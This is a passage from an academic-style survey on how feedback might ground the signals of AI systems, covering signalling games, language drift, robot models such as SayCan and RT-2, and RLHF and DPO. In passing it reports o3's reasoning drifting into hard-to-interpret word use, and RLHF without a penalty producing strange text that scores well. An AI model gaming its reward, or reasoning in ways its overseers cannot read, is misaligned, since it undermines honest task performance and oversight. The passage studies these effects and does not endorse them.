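When each player had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. This worked almost perfectly in training but only 25.6% of the time for new combinations of features. Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols did not produce a compositional code either. The same answer symbol meant different things in the first and second rounds.

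The researchers finally limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it could not tell which round it was in. The questioner then consistently used one symbol to ask for the colour, and a given answer to that question always meant blue. The reward had been the same throughout, and the code became compositional because the restrictions limited the other ways of earning it.

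Introducing new learners can have a similar effect. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) uses the same game but periodically replaces some of the networks with untrained ones, which favours codes that are easier to learn.

A receiver may also treat a message with several parts as a single unit. In the usual urn model, the receiver has a separate urn for each complete message, so what it learns about "purple square" has no effect on how it interprets "purple circle". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes receivers that learn from the parts of a message instead.

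### Messages that change nothing

Even an informative signal may play no part in communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) let networks exchange messages in simple games where each player's payoff depended on what both did. Some players sent messages that were good predictors of their own next actions. The other player's behaviour did not depend on these messages, though an observer might have taken them for announcements.

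The messages were a by-product of how the networks worked. A network that uses the same internal state to choose both a message and an act can produce messages that correlate with its acts, even if no other agent responds to them. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguished positive signalling, in which a message depends on what its sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message affects its receiver. They found that most measures then in use tested only for positive signalling.

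Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the best reply to each message is act 1 in half of the games and act 2 in the other half, depending on the payoffs. A receiver that always replies correctly will perform each act equally often after every message, so on average it will look as if it ignores the messages. Lowe and colleagues propose keeping the situation fixed, substituting each possible message in turn, and measuring how the probabilities of the receiver's acts change.

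Removing the channel is a weaker test. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that success might fall because the extra parts of the network had helped the players learn in some way other than by carrying messages.

### About the state, the act or both

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content that a signal can have. Its informational content is the set of probabilities that the states have once the signal has occurred. Its functional content depends on what keeps the code in use. A signal has functional content only if selection or learning maintains the players' behaviour and the receiver responds differently to it than to some other signal. The content is then the state that helps to maintain the code because, in that state, the response gives both players more than they would get on average from the best act without signals.

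In the three-state code, a receiver who always performed the same act would succeed a third of the time. Suppose the receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 in 80% of cases and act 2 in the other 20%. In state 2 the players succeed only 20% of the time, which is worse than a third, so state 2 does not help to maintain the response. The functional content of signal 1 is therefore "state 1", but its informational content is still "state 1 or state 2" because the sender uses it equally often in both states.

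This difference allows a signal to be false. In another of their examples, males signal their quality to females, and low-quality males sometimes send the signal for high quality. At equilibrium, half of the males sending it are of low quality, so the signal doesn't rule out either quality. But females keep responding to it because mating benefits them when the male is of high quality. The signal's functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false when a low-quality male sends it. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) reaches a similar result by taking a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states have different signals.

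On both accounts, the content of a signal is a state of the world. But one lantern in Boston could have meant "they are coming by land" or "guard the road". In the two-state game, signal A is perfectly correlated with both a state and an act, and every reward depended on both, so neither reading is better supported. Ruth Millikan has argued that many simple signals describe and direct at the same time, which seems the most natural view here.

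A richer game can distinguish descriptions from instructions. A signal looks more like a description if the receiver uses it for different acts depending on what else it knows, and more like an instruction if several states that call for the same act share it. In the picture game, the symbol cannot mean "choose the left one", because the receiver gets the pictures in random order. It could still mean either "the target has more of this property" or "choose the one with more of this property".

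Neither reading involves beavers or telephones, which is why the result with noise is important. If a symbol meant "beaver", it would be false of every noise input, and the players' success with noise would be a coincidence. A symbol meaning that the target has more of some low-level property would explain their success, because it would usually be true of the noise inputs too.

The noise test cannot by itself determine the symbols' content on theories that rely on history, because the networks were not trained on noise, but it is good evidence of what they relied on during training. In the game where both players saw the same two pictures, they could use any difference between the pictures, so reward never favoured recognising beavers. When the players saw different beavers, they had to use a property that pictures of beavers tended to share, which connects the symbols more closely with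 kinds of object. The success with noise still shows that the players could succeed without recognising any kind.

The definition of functional content does not settle this either, because someone has to list the possible states first. Each symbol's content will be a mixture of kinds if the list contains kinds of object, or a comparison if it contains comparisons between pictures. Experiments like Bouchacourt and Baroni's give a reason to choose one list over the other.

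### Language models as players

Language models can now play these games without updating their parameters, using the record of earlier rounds in their input. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) put models in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two models each chose a name from a list and gained points if their choices matched. Each model could see only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. A small minority that consistently chose a different name could sometimes make the group switch to it.

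The players used these names only to match each other's choices. The names weren't paired with any object, and any name would have worked if the other player chose it too. The groups had a convention in Lewis's sense, but on a theory like Shea's the names were at most about what the other player would choose.

In *Searching for Structure*, Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef (2025) had language models learn artificial words and use them to pick out objects. The words had no system at first, but repeated use gave them some structure that helped the models communicate. Passing the language from one model to the next made it easier to learn but sometimes left it with too few distinct words. As with Barrett and Zollman's urns, a code can be stable and easy to use while failing to distinguish things it should.

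### Language drift

When agents start with English but are rewarded only for finishing a task, training can gradually change how they use words, which researchers call language drift. In an early case from 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. When both bots learned from the results, their messages moved away from human language. To limit this, the researchers trained one bot against a fixed partner that used ordinary English, and mixed in further training on human conversations.

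Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela (2019) used translation to study the problem in *Countering language drift via visual grounding*. One network translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The researchers then rewarded them only for the German, and the English drifted because no English speaker had to understand it. The functional content of an English word became whatever made the second network's German correct.

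One remedy was to reward the first network for sentences to which a language model assigned high probability. This kept the English fluent, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. The researchers therefore also required the English to pick out the picture that the original sentence described. Combining the two worked best.

Yuchen Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, reduced drift and improved task performance without using pictures or a separate language model. They repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and had the original learn by imitating the copy's messages. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes a more restrictive method, in which a language model proposes several sentences and reward trains only the choice among them. Even then, two agents could come to describe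 a picture with a well-formed English sentence that no English speaker would choose for it.

A model's language can also drift when it writes only for itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that a model rewarded for correct answers began mixing languages in its written reasoning. An extra reward for keeping to one language reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that OpenAI's o3 used English words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret.

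Such a word may have taken on a new function, or it may be a by-product like the messages that Lowe's players ignored. Reading more of the model's reasoning may not be enough to tell which. A better test would be to replace the word and see whether the rest of the reasoning or the answer changes.

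## Robots: from SayCan to vision-language-action models

A robot in a kitchen handles actual cans and sponges, so its success depends on more than a game's records or a message on a screen. Robots are therefore a promising case for the idea that feedback can connect words to things. But a robot's words and movements often come from different programs or different stages of training, so feedback about success may have shaped only the movements.

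### A language model that plans for a robot

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system in which a large language model planned actions for a one-armed wheeled robot. The robot worked in an office kitchen with 15 ordinary objects, such as drinks, snacks and a sponge. The language model, Google's PaLM, had learned from text. Such a model can describe how to clean up a spill, but it may well suggest a vacuum cleaner when the room has none.

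SayCan therefore restricted PaLM to a list of skills that the robot had, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step it gave each skill a score:

score = P(description | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | current situation, description)

The first factor is the probability that PaLM assigned to the description as the next line of a plan, a measure of how useful the skill would be. The second estimates how likely the robot was to complete the skill from where it stood. For picking things up, this estimate came from a value function, a network that predicts future reward from the camera image and the description.

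Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" when the robot has a can in view but no sponge. With made-up numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | How useful (PaLM) | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pick up the can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

If the robot had relied on PaLM's probabilities alone, it would have tried to pick up a sponge that was not there. Using the product makes it look for one first. Once it has found a sponge, its chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, which gives that skill the highest score. SayCan adds each chosen step to PaLM's prompt and continues until the best option is "done". In the researchers' example, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user.

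The team tried 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. Human raters approved 84% of the plans, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions successfully. In the real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers left out the estimates of success, raters approved only 67% of the plans. The difference was largest for instructions where the right plan depended on what the robot had already done, such as a request to put a Coke on the counter when it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the estimates.

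### Whether the robot gave PaLM's words a meaning

Ahn and colleagues describe the value functions as grounding the language model in the physical world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot's body "adds nothing" to the language model in terms of referential grounding. The results of the robot's actions never changed PaLM's parameters. If the gripper dropped the sponge, SayCan still added the step to PaLM's text as though it had worked.

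So whatever connection PaLM's word "sponge" had to sponges, putting PaLM in the robot did not change it. In their conclusion, Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and list SayCan among the systems that fail to acquire grounded states at all. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the robot added no grounding, because attaching a robot to PaLM could not remove any grounding PaLM already had from text.

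The value function for picking things up has a better claim to grounding. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the robot completed the skill and 0 when it did not. If it had given "pick up the apple" a high score in front of an empty counter, failed attempts would have brought the score down. The score therefore has the function of tracking whether the robot can pick up the apple from there, and a high score is wrong when the robot can't. Outcomes did not shape SayCan's estimates for placing objects, which the researchers based on the state of the gripper, or for driving around, which they based on distance.

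The reinforcement learning, however, took place in a simulator, so the rewards depended on virtual apples. A separate network altered the simulated images to look more realistic. The team later tested successive versions of the robot's skills on real objects and moved the better ones into SayCan. This selection was much coarser than training, but it did depend on how well the robot handled real objects.

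"Sponge" thus had two histories within one robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a later blog post that each part of an AI system may get its content from a different history, and SayCan fits this suggestion well.

They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, and they use SayCan as evidence that it is not sufficient. They use CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, to make a similar point about cameras. CLIP connects words with pictures, but its training counted only correct matching as success, so they doubt that it gained states with the function of tracking things in the world.

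The claim that grounding does not require a body depends on a separate argument that chatbots, which have no bodies, acquire grounding when developers train them to be accurate. Someone who rejects that argument can still agree that a body is not enough for grounding.

### Movements written as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained the language-capable network itself to move a robot. They called the result a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements.

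The researchers started with networks trained on web pages to answer questions about pictures. Since these networks produced text, the researchers wrote the robot's movements as text too, using eight whole numbers for each movement. The first number encoded whether to stop, the next three how far to move the gripper in each direction, the next three how far to turn it, and the last how far to open it. Every distance or angle had 256 possible values, and they assigned each value to one of the network's existing tokens.

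The researchers added a short written plan to the training examples for one version of RT-2. One example pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with a plan to pick up a chocolate snack bar and the numbers "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". When RT-2 controls a robot, each set of eight numbers produces one small movement, and the network then uses a new camera image to choose the next set. The largest version could do this one to three times a second.

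The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The researchers mixed them with the original web data, which helped the network keep what it had already learned. On familiar tasks, RT-2 succeeded just over 90% of the time, about the same as RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same demonstrations but not the web data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

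Brohan and colleagues also tried instructions that used ideas missing from the demonstrations, such as moving a can to Taylor Swift, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The better version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. Most of the improvement came from prior training on web data. A smaller RT-2 succeeded in 44% of the unfamiliar conditions with web training, but in only 9% when it started from random weights.

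But the web data did not teach the robot any new movements. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel and at grasping things by the handle. The demonstrations taught it how to move a can to whatever the instruction picked out. Nothing in them linked the name "Taylor Swift" to her face; the network learned that link from the web.

### What copying a demonstrator selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think training like RT-2's plausibly gives a network new world-involving functions. In their view, it selects states that carry information about objects because these states improve performance on physical tasks. Strictly speaking, though, RT-2's training compared the numbers the network predicted with those the demonstrator's movement had produced, and never measured performance on a physical task.

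Their conclusion may still be right, for a different reason. Demonstrators move the gripper towards a can because the can is there. To predict their movements, a network usually has to find the can in the picture, and if it locates the can too far to the left, its prediction will also be wrong. Tracking the can then explains how the network matches the demonstrator. On a theory like Shea's, this could be enough for a state to be about the can's position, even if the feedback rewarded only matching.

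Success can also influence training through the choice of examples to imitate. The SayCan team collected 276,000 attempts that robots had made using learned policies, and kept only about 12,000 successful ones as extra examples for imitation. A network trained on these reproduces movements that worked, but it did not achieve those successes itself. The same was true when Liu's team used scripted teachers for games.

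This leaves two weaknesses. If the can is always in the same place, the network can match the demonstrator's movements without locating the can. And because the network never learns the results of its own movements, small errors accumulate. A gripper that strays slightly from the demonstrated path reaches a position absent from the demonstrations, where the network's next prediction is likely to be worse.

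In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models as systems whose training couples perception, action and success. They write that some of these systems' states survive training because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". This applies more directly to a model that also learns from its own attempts than to one that only imitates, since in imitation the demonstrator's actions produced the outcome.

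### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The researchers then had it practise particular tasks, such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The method has four stages:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
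2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
3. A program uses these predictions to judge each stretch of movement, and labels it "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
4. The main network learns to reproduce all the recorded movements, good and bad, with their labels. When the robot goes back to work, it gets the label "Advantage: positive", and so produces the kind of movement that helped before.

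The judgement in the third stage uses this quantity:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Each step has a reward of −1, and V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. Suppose the second network predicts 100 more steps for a half-folded shirt. If ten steps later it predicts 80 more, then A = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the fold is going better than expected. If the shirt has slipped and the prediction is now 110, then A = −10 − 110 + 100 = −20. The label is positive if A is above a threshold. An operator's corrections always get the positive label.

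After practice, the robot's hourly output more than doubled both for making espresso and for folding varied laundry items, and its failures on these tasks roughly halved. It could make espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar faced up, starting from a layout that often led the model to fold it wrongly before practice. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

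In the collar test, the feedback depended on how the shirt ended up, regardless of what a demonstrator would have done. If some state in the network tracks the collar, it has the kind of history that Shea's theory requires, because it helped to produce a result that later training reinforced. People still judged the results, so a badly folded shirt that looked right to them would have counted as a success, although it is fairly easy to see which way a collar faces.

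The main network still learned by copying recorded movements, but the labels assign credit for a result to the earlier movements that led to it. Butlin thinks supervised learning lacks this kind of credit assignment.

The method did much less for the model's words than for its movements. Before it moves, the model writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup". During training, the advantage label came after this text, so it affected only the movements and did not make the model less likely to repeat an instruction that had led to a failed attempt. The researchers also specialised the model for one task at a time, and a robot that practises only folding can get better at it even if the word "fold" has no effect on what it does.

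### The models of 2026

Physical Intelligence has since released π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues present in *π0.7* (2026) as a steerable, general-purpose robot model. In one of the company's results, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade arms. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks, but it could not fold clothes with them by repeating the movements recorded on the small ones. This suggests that what it had learned about folding had more to do with the cloth than with the motions of a particular arm.

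In October, Physical Intelligence announced a trial service that lets other developers fine-tune its latest models on data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). In November, Shao reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began running robots (*OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026).

If nobody trains such a model on the results of the robot's actions, running the robot does not further ground its words, just as it did not for PaLM in SayCan. The words may already be grounded through other training, perhaps including practice with software tools.

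### Changing the instruction

A robot that fetches the soup when someone asks for soup may be responding to the word, or it may fetch the soup in that scene whatever it is asked. Two teams tested this in 2025 with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Many vision-language-action models succeed in more than 90% of these tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where the objects start.

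*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of them. Only RIPT-VLA, among these three, had also been trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

| Model | Original tasks | Reworded instruction | Different camera view | Different starting position of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
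| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.1% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

On average, rewording the instruction did less harm than almost any other change. To test whether this was because the models understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a group of tasks that each involved a different object, and much worse only on long tasks. Blacking out the cameras reduced success almost to zero in every model they tried it on.

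They then changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about salad dressing with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before and reached for the salad dressing.

Some tasks do depend on the words. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which the command "do something" replaced every instruction. The model was π0 with an added method for guiding its actions. It succeeded in 96.2% of the tasks in which the objects on the table gave away what to do. In another group, where every task used the same scene and only the instruction differed, it succeeded in 5.4%. (Fei and colleagues did not report a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT on this second group,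 so models may differ here.)

The likely explanation is the same as in CoinRun. Training does not make a network use the instruction if the scene alone is enough to predict the right movement.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have improved since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions, and a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.0% and 83.9%. But rewording doesn't lower the score of a robot that ignores its instructions, so a high score with reworded instructions is weak evidence of understanding. *RoboSeed* gives a similar caution about its own figure. Changing the target is a better test, because a robot that ignores its instructions will fetch the wrong thing.

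### Grounded movement and grounded words

The LIBERO experiments also raise doubts about the movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the dressing's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than a short distance from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, which had more varied training, worked up to about twice that distance before it also failed.

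In training, the bottle had always been in its usual place, so the place could serve as a proxy for the bottle. Millikan's theory suggests that the arm misrepresented the bottle as being there, because the demonstrated movement had worked only when the bottle was there. Neander's theory suggests that the network's state represented only the place or the familiar look of the scene, because the network hardly responded to the bottle.

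In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts at all. A modest example would be a state that means something like "where the gripper goes in this scene".

RT-2 shows that a robot can use words to decide what to do. Its test instructions included moving an apple to the cup of the same colour and moving it to the cup of a different colour, and a robot that always made the same move could not follow both. But RT-2 learned to link words with colours, faces or numbers mostly from web data, and the robot's own successes did not contribute.

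A robot's success can help ground a word only if the word changes what counts as success, as "pencil" did for Hermann's agent. A real robot could practise the same way, with soup and tomato sauce on one table and a success label that depends on which one someone asked for.

Reinforcement learning without this kind of variation may not help much. RIPT-VLA had learned from the results of its own attempts, but its performance fell about as much as OpenVLA-OFT's when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions or changed the arm's starting position.

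## Chatbots trained on human preferences: the argument that fine-tuning gives reference to the world

A robot can succeed while ignoring its instructions, because training rewards only its movements. A chatbot produces words, so feedback on its success has to be feedback on those words. In preference fine-tuning, people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known argument for grounding in chatbots starts from the fact that if people prefer an answer because it is true, the reward depends on how things are in the world, even though the model receives and produces only text.

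### From a pair of answers to a changed model

After pre-training, a model continues text in likely ways. Given a question, it might answer it, or it might add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers usually begin by training it on instructions paired with good responses. They then turn to preferences, partly because it is easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages:

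1. The model writes several answers to each question, and human raters say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking supplied many pairs.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

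To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points more than the other, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

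In the third stage, the language model should earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Training therefore tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is a question and y is an answer. π gives the probabilities of answers under the model in training, and π₀ gives them under the model before this stage. The second average measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange text that scores well.

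This trade-off has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the original model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. The reward model scores "Canberra" 2 points higher. With β = 1, the best policy answers "Canberra" 83% of the time. With β = 4, it does so only 52% of the time, because the penalty for moving away from the original model is larger.

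Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. They solved the last equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, it cancels out, leaving

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)]

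Developers can now adjust the language model itself until this formula assigns a high probability to the raters' choices. At the start π equals π₀, so the formula gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 40% to 60% and lowers that of "Sydney" from 60% to 40%, then with β = 1 the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers "Canberra".

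Neither method checks an answer against the world. The training program receives questions, answers and records of which answers people chose, so the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia can affect training only by affecting those choices.

### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their argument in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and published the final version in 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

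1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if selection or learning kept it because it did.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the text it learned from.
3. Preference fine-tuning is a form of selection, which strengthens the states that lead to preferred answers.
4. When raters prefer answers for being accurate, their preferences depend on how things are in the world.
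5. Fine-tuning of this kind therefore selects some states because they carry information about the world, which gives those states a world-involving function.
6. So these states are referentially grounded, and so are the answers they help to produce.

In the paper's deliberately simple example, judges compare pairs of answers based only on which contains more truth and less falsehood. Developers then apply DPO to a model that can already follow instructions. Success now depends on whether the answer matches the facts, and training strengthens the states that help the model succeed.

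Real raters usually also judge how helpful and harmless an answer is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these standards depend on the world too. Advice about a dripping tap is helpful only if following it stops the drip. But they regard accuracy as the clearest case and limit their conclusion to subjects where the tuning emphasised accuracy. They also argue that text prediction alone can sometimes suffice, as when a network trained only on records of the board game Othello develops states that track the board.

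The second premise relies on an indirect link, but people rely on such links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that there was a coconut near the writer. This is less of a problem for lasting facts. Across many texts, how people write about Poland and Warsaw depends on which city is the capital.

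The third premise compares training with natural selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the comparison. Mutations occur at random, while training moves a network's parameters in the direction that improves its score, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes provide a standard for what counts as working properly. They say that the function of a particular arrangement of parameters is its role in reducing the training error. This function alone would not give the network reference to the world, since a network can reduce its error at predicting text whether or not the text is true. The argument therefore needs the fourth premise, about why raters choose as they do.

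### Why a model that often errs can still be grounded

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that chatbots' words can be tied to the world even though chatbots sometimes make up facts. On their account, grounding depends on a state's function, and a state can often fail at its function, as the monkeys' eagle call may. A tuned model that gives the wrong length for a river has made a mistake about the river, provided the state behind the answer was selected for carrying information about such things.

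A model whose only function is to predict text would not be mistaken in this sense when it repeats a writer's false belief.

The reply has a limit, because the first premise also requires the model's states to carry information about the world. A model may produce a birthday for an obscure person about whom it has learned almost nothing. If its states vary independently of such people's real birthdays, tuning could not have selected those states for carrying that information. The model may therefore be well grounded on capital cities but not at all on the birthdays of obscure people.

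### Butlin's medical chatbot

Butlin had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by asking what a system is for. He imagined a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To do this well, it would probably build a record of the patient's condition, such as a red patch of skin on the calf, and combine it with stored medical knowledge. The accuracy of its advice would tend to depend on the accuracy of this record. Butlin concluded that such a chatbot could represent skin and rashes, even though it would receive only typed words.

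Butlin denied this of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because its function was to produce likely continuations of text. To do that, it needed to represent the word "rash" and how people use it, but not rashes themselves. GPT-3 got 64.3% of the questions right in one trivia test, which could be taken as evidence that it represented facts about the world. Butlin replied that true sentences are often also common ones. GPT-3 might name Richard I as the king before John because it represents the succession, or because it represents that such sentences are frequent. He favoured the second explanation because GPT-3 would probably repeat common misconceptions too.

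Someone could also use GPT-3 to give medical advice, and one might think that this gives it a medical function. Butlin answered by distinguishing two kinds of function. A chair's proper function is to be sat on, because that purpose guided the person who made it. If someone stands on it to change a light bulb, this is an expedient function, a use that had no influence on the chair's form. Butlin held that only proper functions determine content, because content is supposed to explain behaviour that an earlier process of selection shaped. (Whether long use can give a deployed model new functions is a further question.)

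Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so in Butlin's terms it can turn giving true answers from an expedient function into a proper one. But his account of proper functions relies on the maker's intentions, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the feedback.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports the negative half of Butlin's argument with a thought experiment about a complex artificial language in which no word refers to anything. A model trained on a large body of text in this language could become as good at predicting the next word as a model trained on ordinary language. Successful prediction therefore does not require that the words refer to anything. Grindrod adds that Butlin has since modified his position.

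Butlin also had to explain how a chatbot that has never felt a headache could share the human concept of one. He appealed to a view, developed by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge in the 1970s, that what a person's word refers to depends partly on other speakers. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he used it in a community that includes people who can. A chatbot could depend on others in the same way if it would stop counting something as a rash on learning that doctors don't count it as one. Butlin also required that a system be able to recombine its concepts, so that if it can represent a red ankle and a swollen knee, it can also represent a swollen ankle.

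Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that models trained only on text can also satisfy these conditions. If experts wrote the text, training on it also corrects what the model counts as a rash. This seems right, so the difference between a chatbot and GPT-3 must lie in their functions rather than in dependence on other speakers.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams's main example illustrates this difference in function. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but the news does not spread for a while, and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it continues to answer "Warsaw".

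After the capital moves, the model itself is unchanged and still answers "Warsaw". This answer is as good as before if the model's task is to predict text, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation, but it is now wrong if the task is to answer truthfully.

Williams follows Shea and decides which description is correct by asking which results the training reinforced. Pre-training reinforces matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning by accurate raters weakens the model's disposition to give false answers, and does so because those answers are false. So a model that has only been pre-trained still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", while a fine-tuned model that gives the same answer is now mistaken about Poland.

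This is the kind of error that a theory of content has to allow for, and it seems natural to attribute it to a chatbot that people consult for facts. But that judgment applies to the model as a whole, and, as Williams points out, knowing a system's task does not settle what its internal states represent. A text predictor might represent the real capitals as a step towards its prediction. For example, it could continue a story about a pupil who is bad at geography by starting from the true answer and then choosing a different one. Conversely, a tuned model might give true answers by relying on which names tend to appear together in text.

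### An experiment to tell the two apart

Williams is interested in structural correspondence, in which relations between a system's states match relations between things outside it. For example, distances on a map match distances on the ground. Inside a language model, the step from the vector for "Poland" to the vector for "Warsaw" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris". This pattern matches both a relation between countries and their capitals and a pattern in how people write.

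A match of this kind proves little because it is easy to find. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. Williams therefore also requires that the relation between the internal states affect what the system does next, and that the system's success depend on how well those states match the thing in question.

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick provided some evidence of the first in 2024. When a model answered the question about Poland, some of its layers added a particular vector, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" tended to become "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

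To test the second, Williams proposes changing the arrangement of the vectors in a layer in two ways. One change would bring it closer to the real relation between countries and capitals, and the other would bring it closer to how often the words occur together. These differ for some countries, since "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". If the model relies on the real relation, the first change should improve its performance more. A model that has only learned to predict text improves by assigning higher probability to likely words, while a tuned model improves by giving more true answers.

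In the closest study Williams discusses, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two models' activity that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. When the input named Tokyo, for example, they could push the activity towards or away from the value matching Tokyo's real position. Pushing it away made the models much worse at identifying which country a city was in, while pushing it closer helped only slightly.

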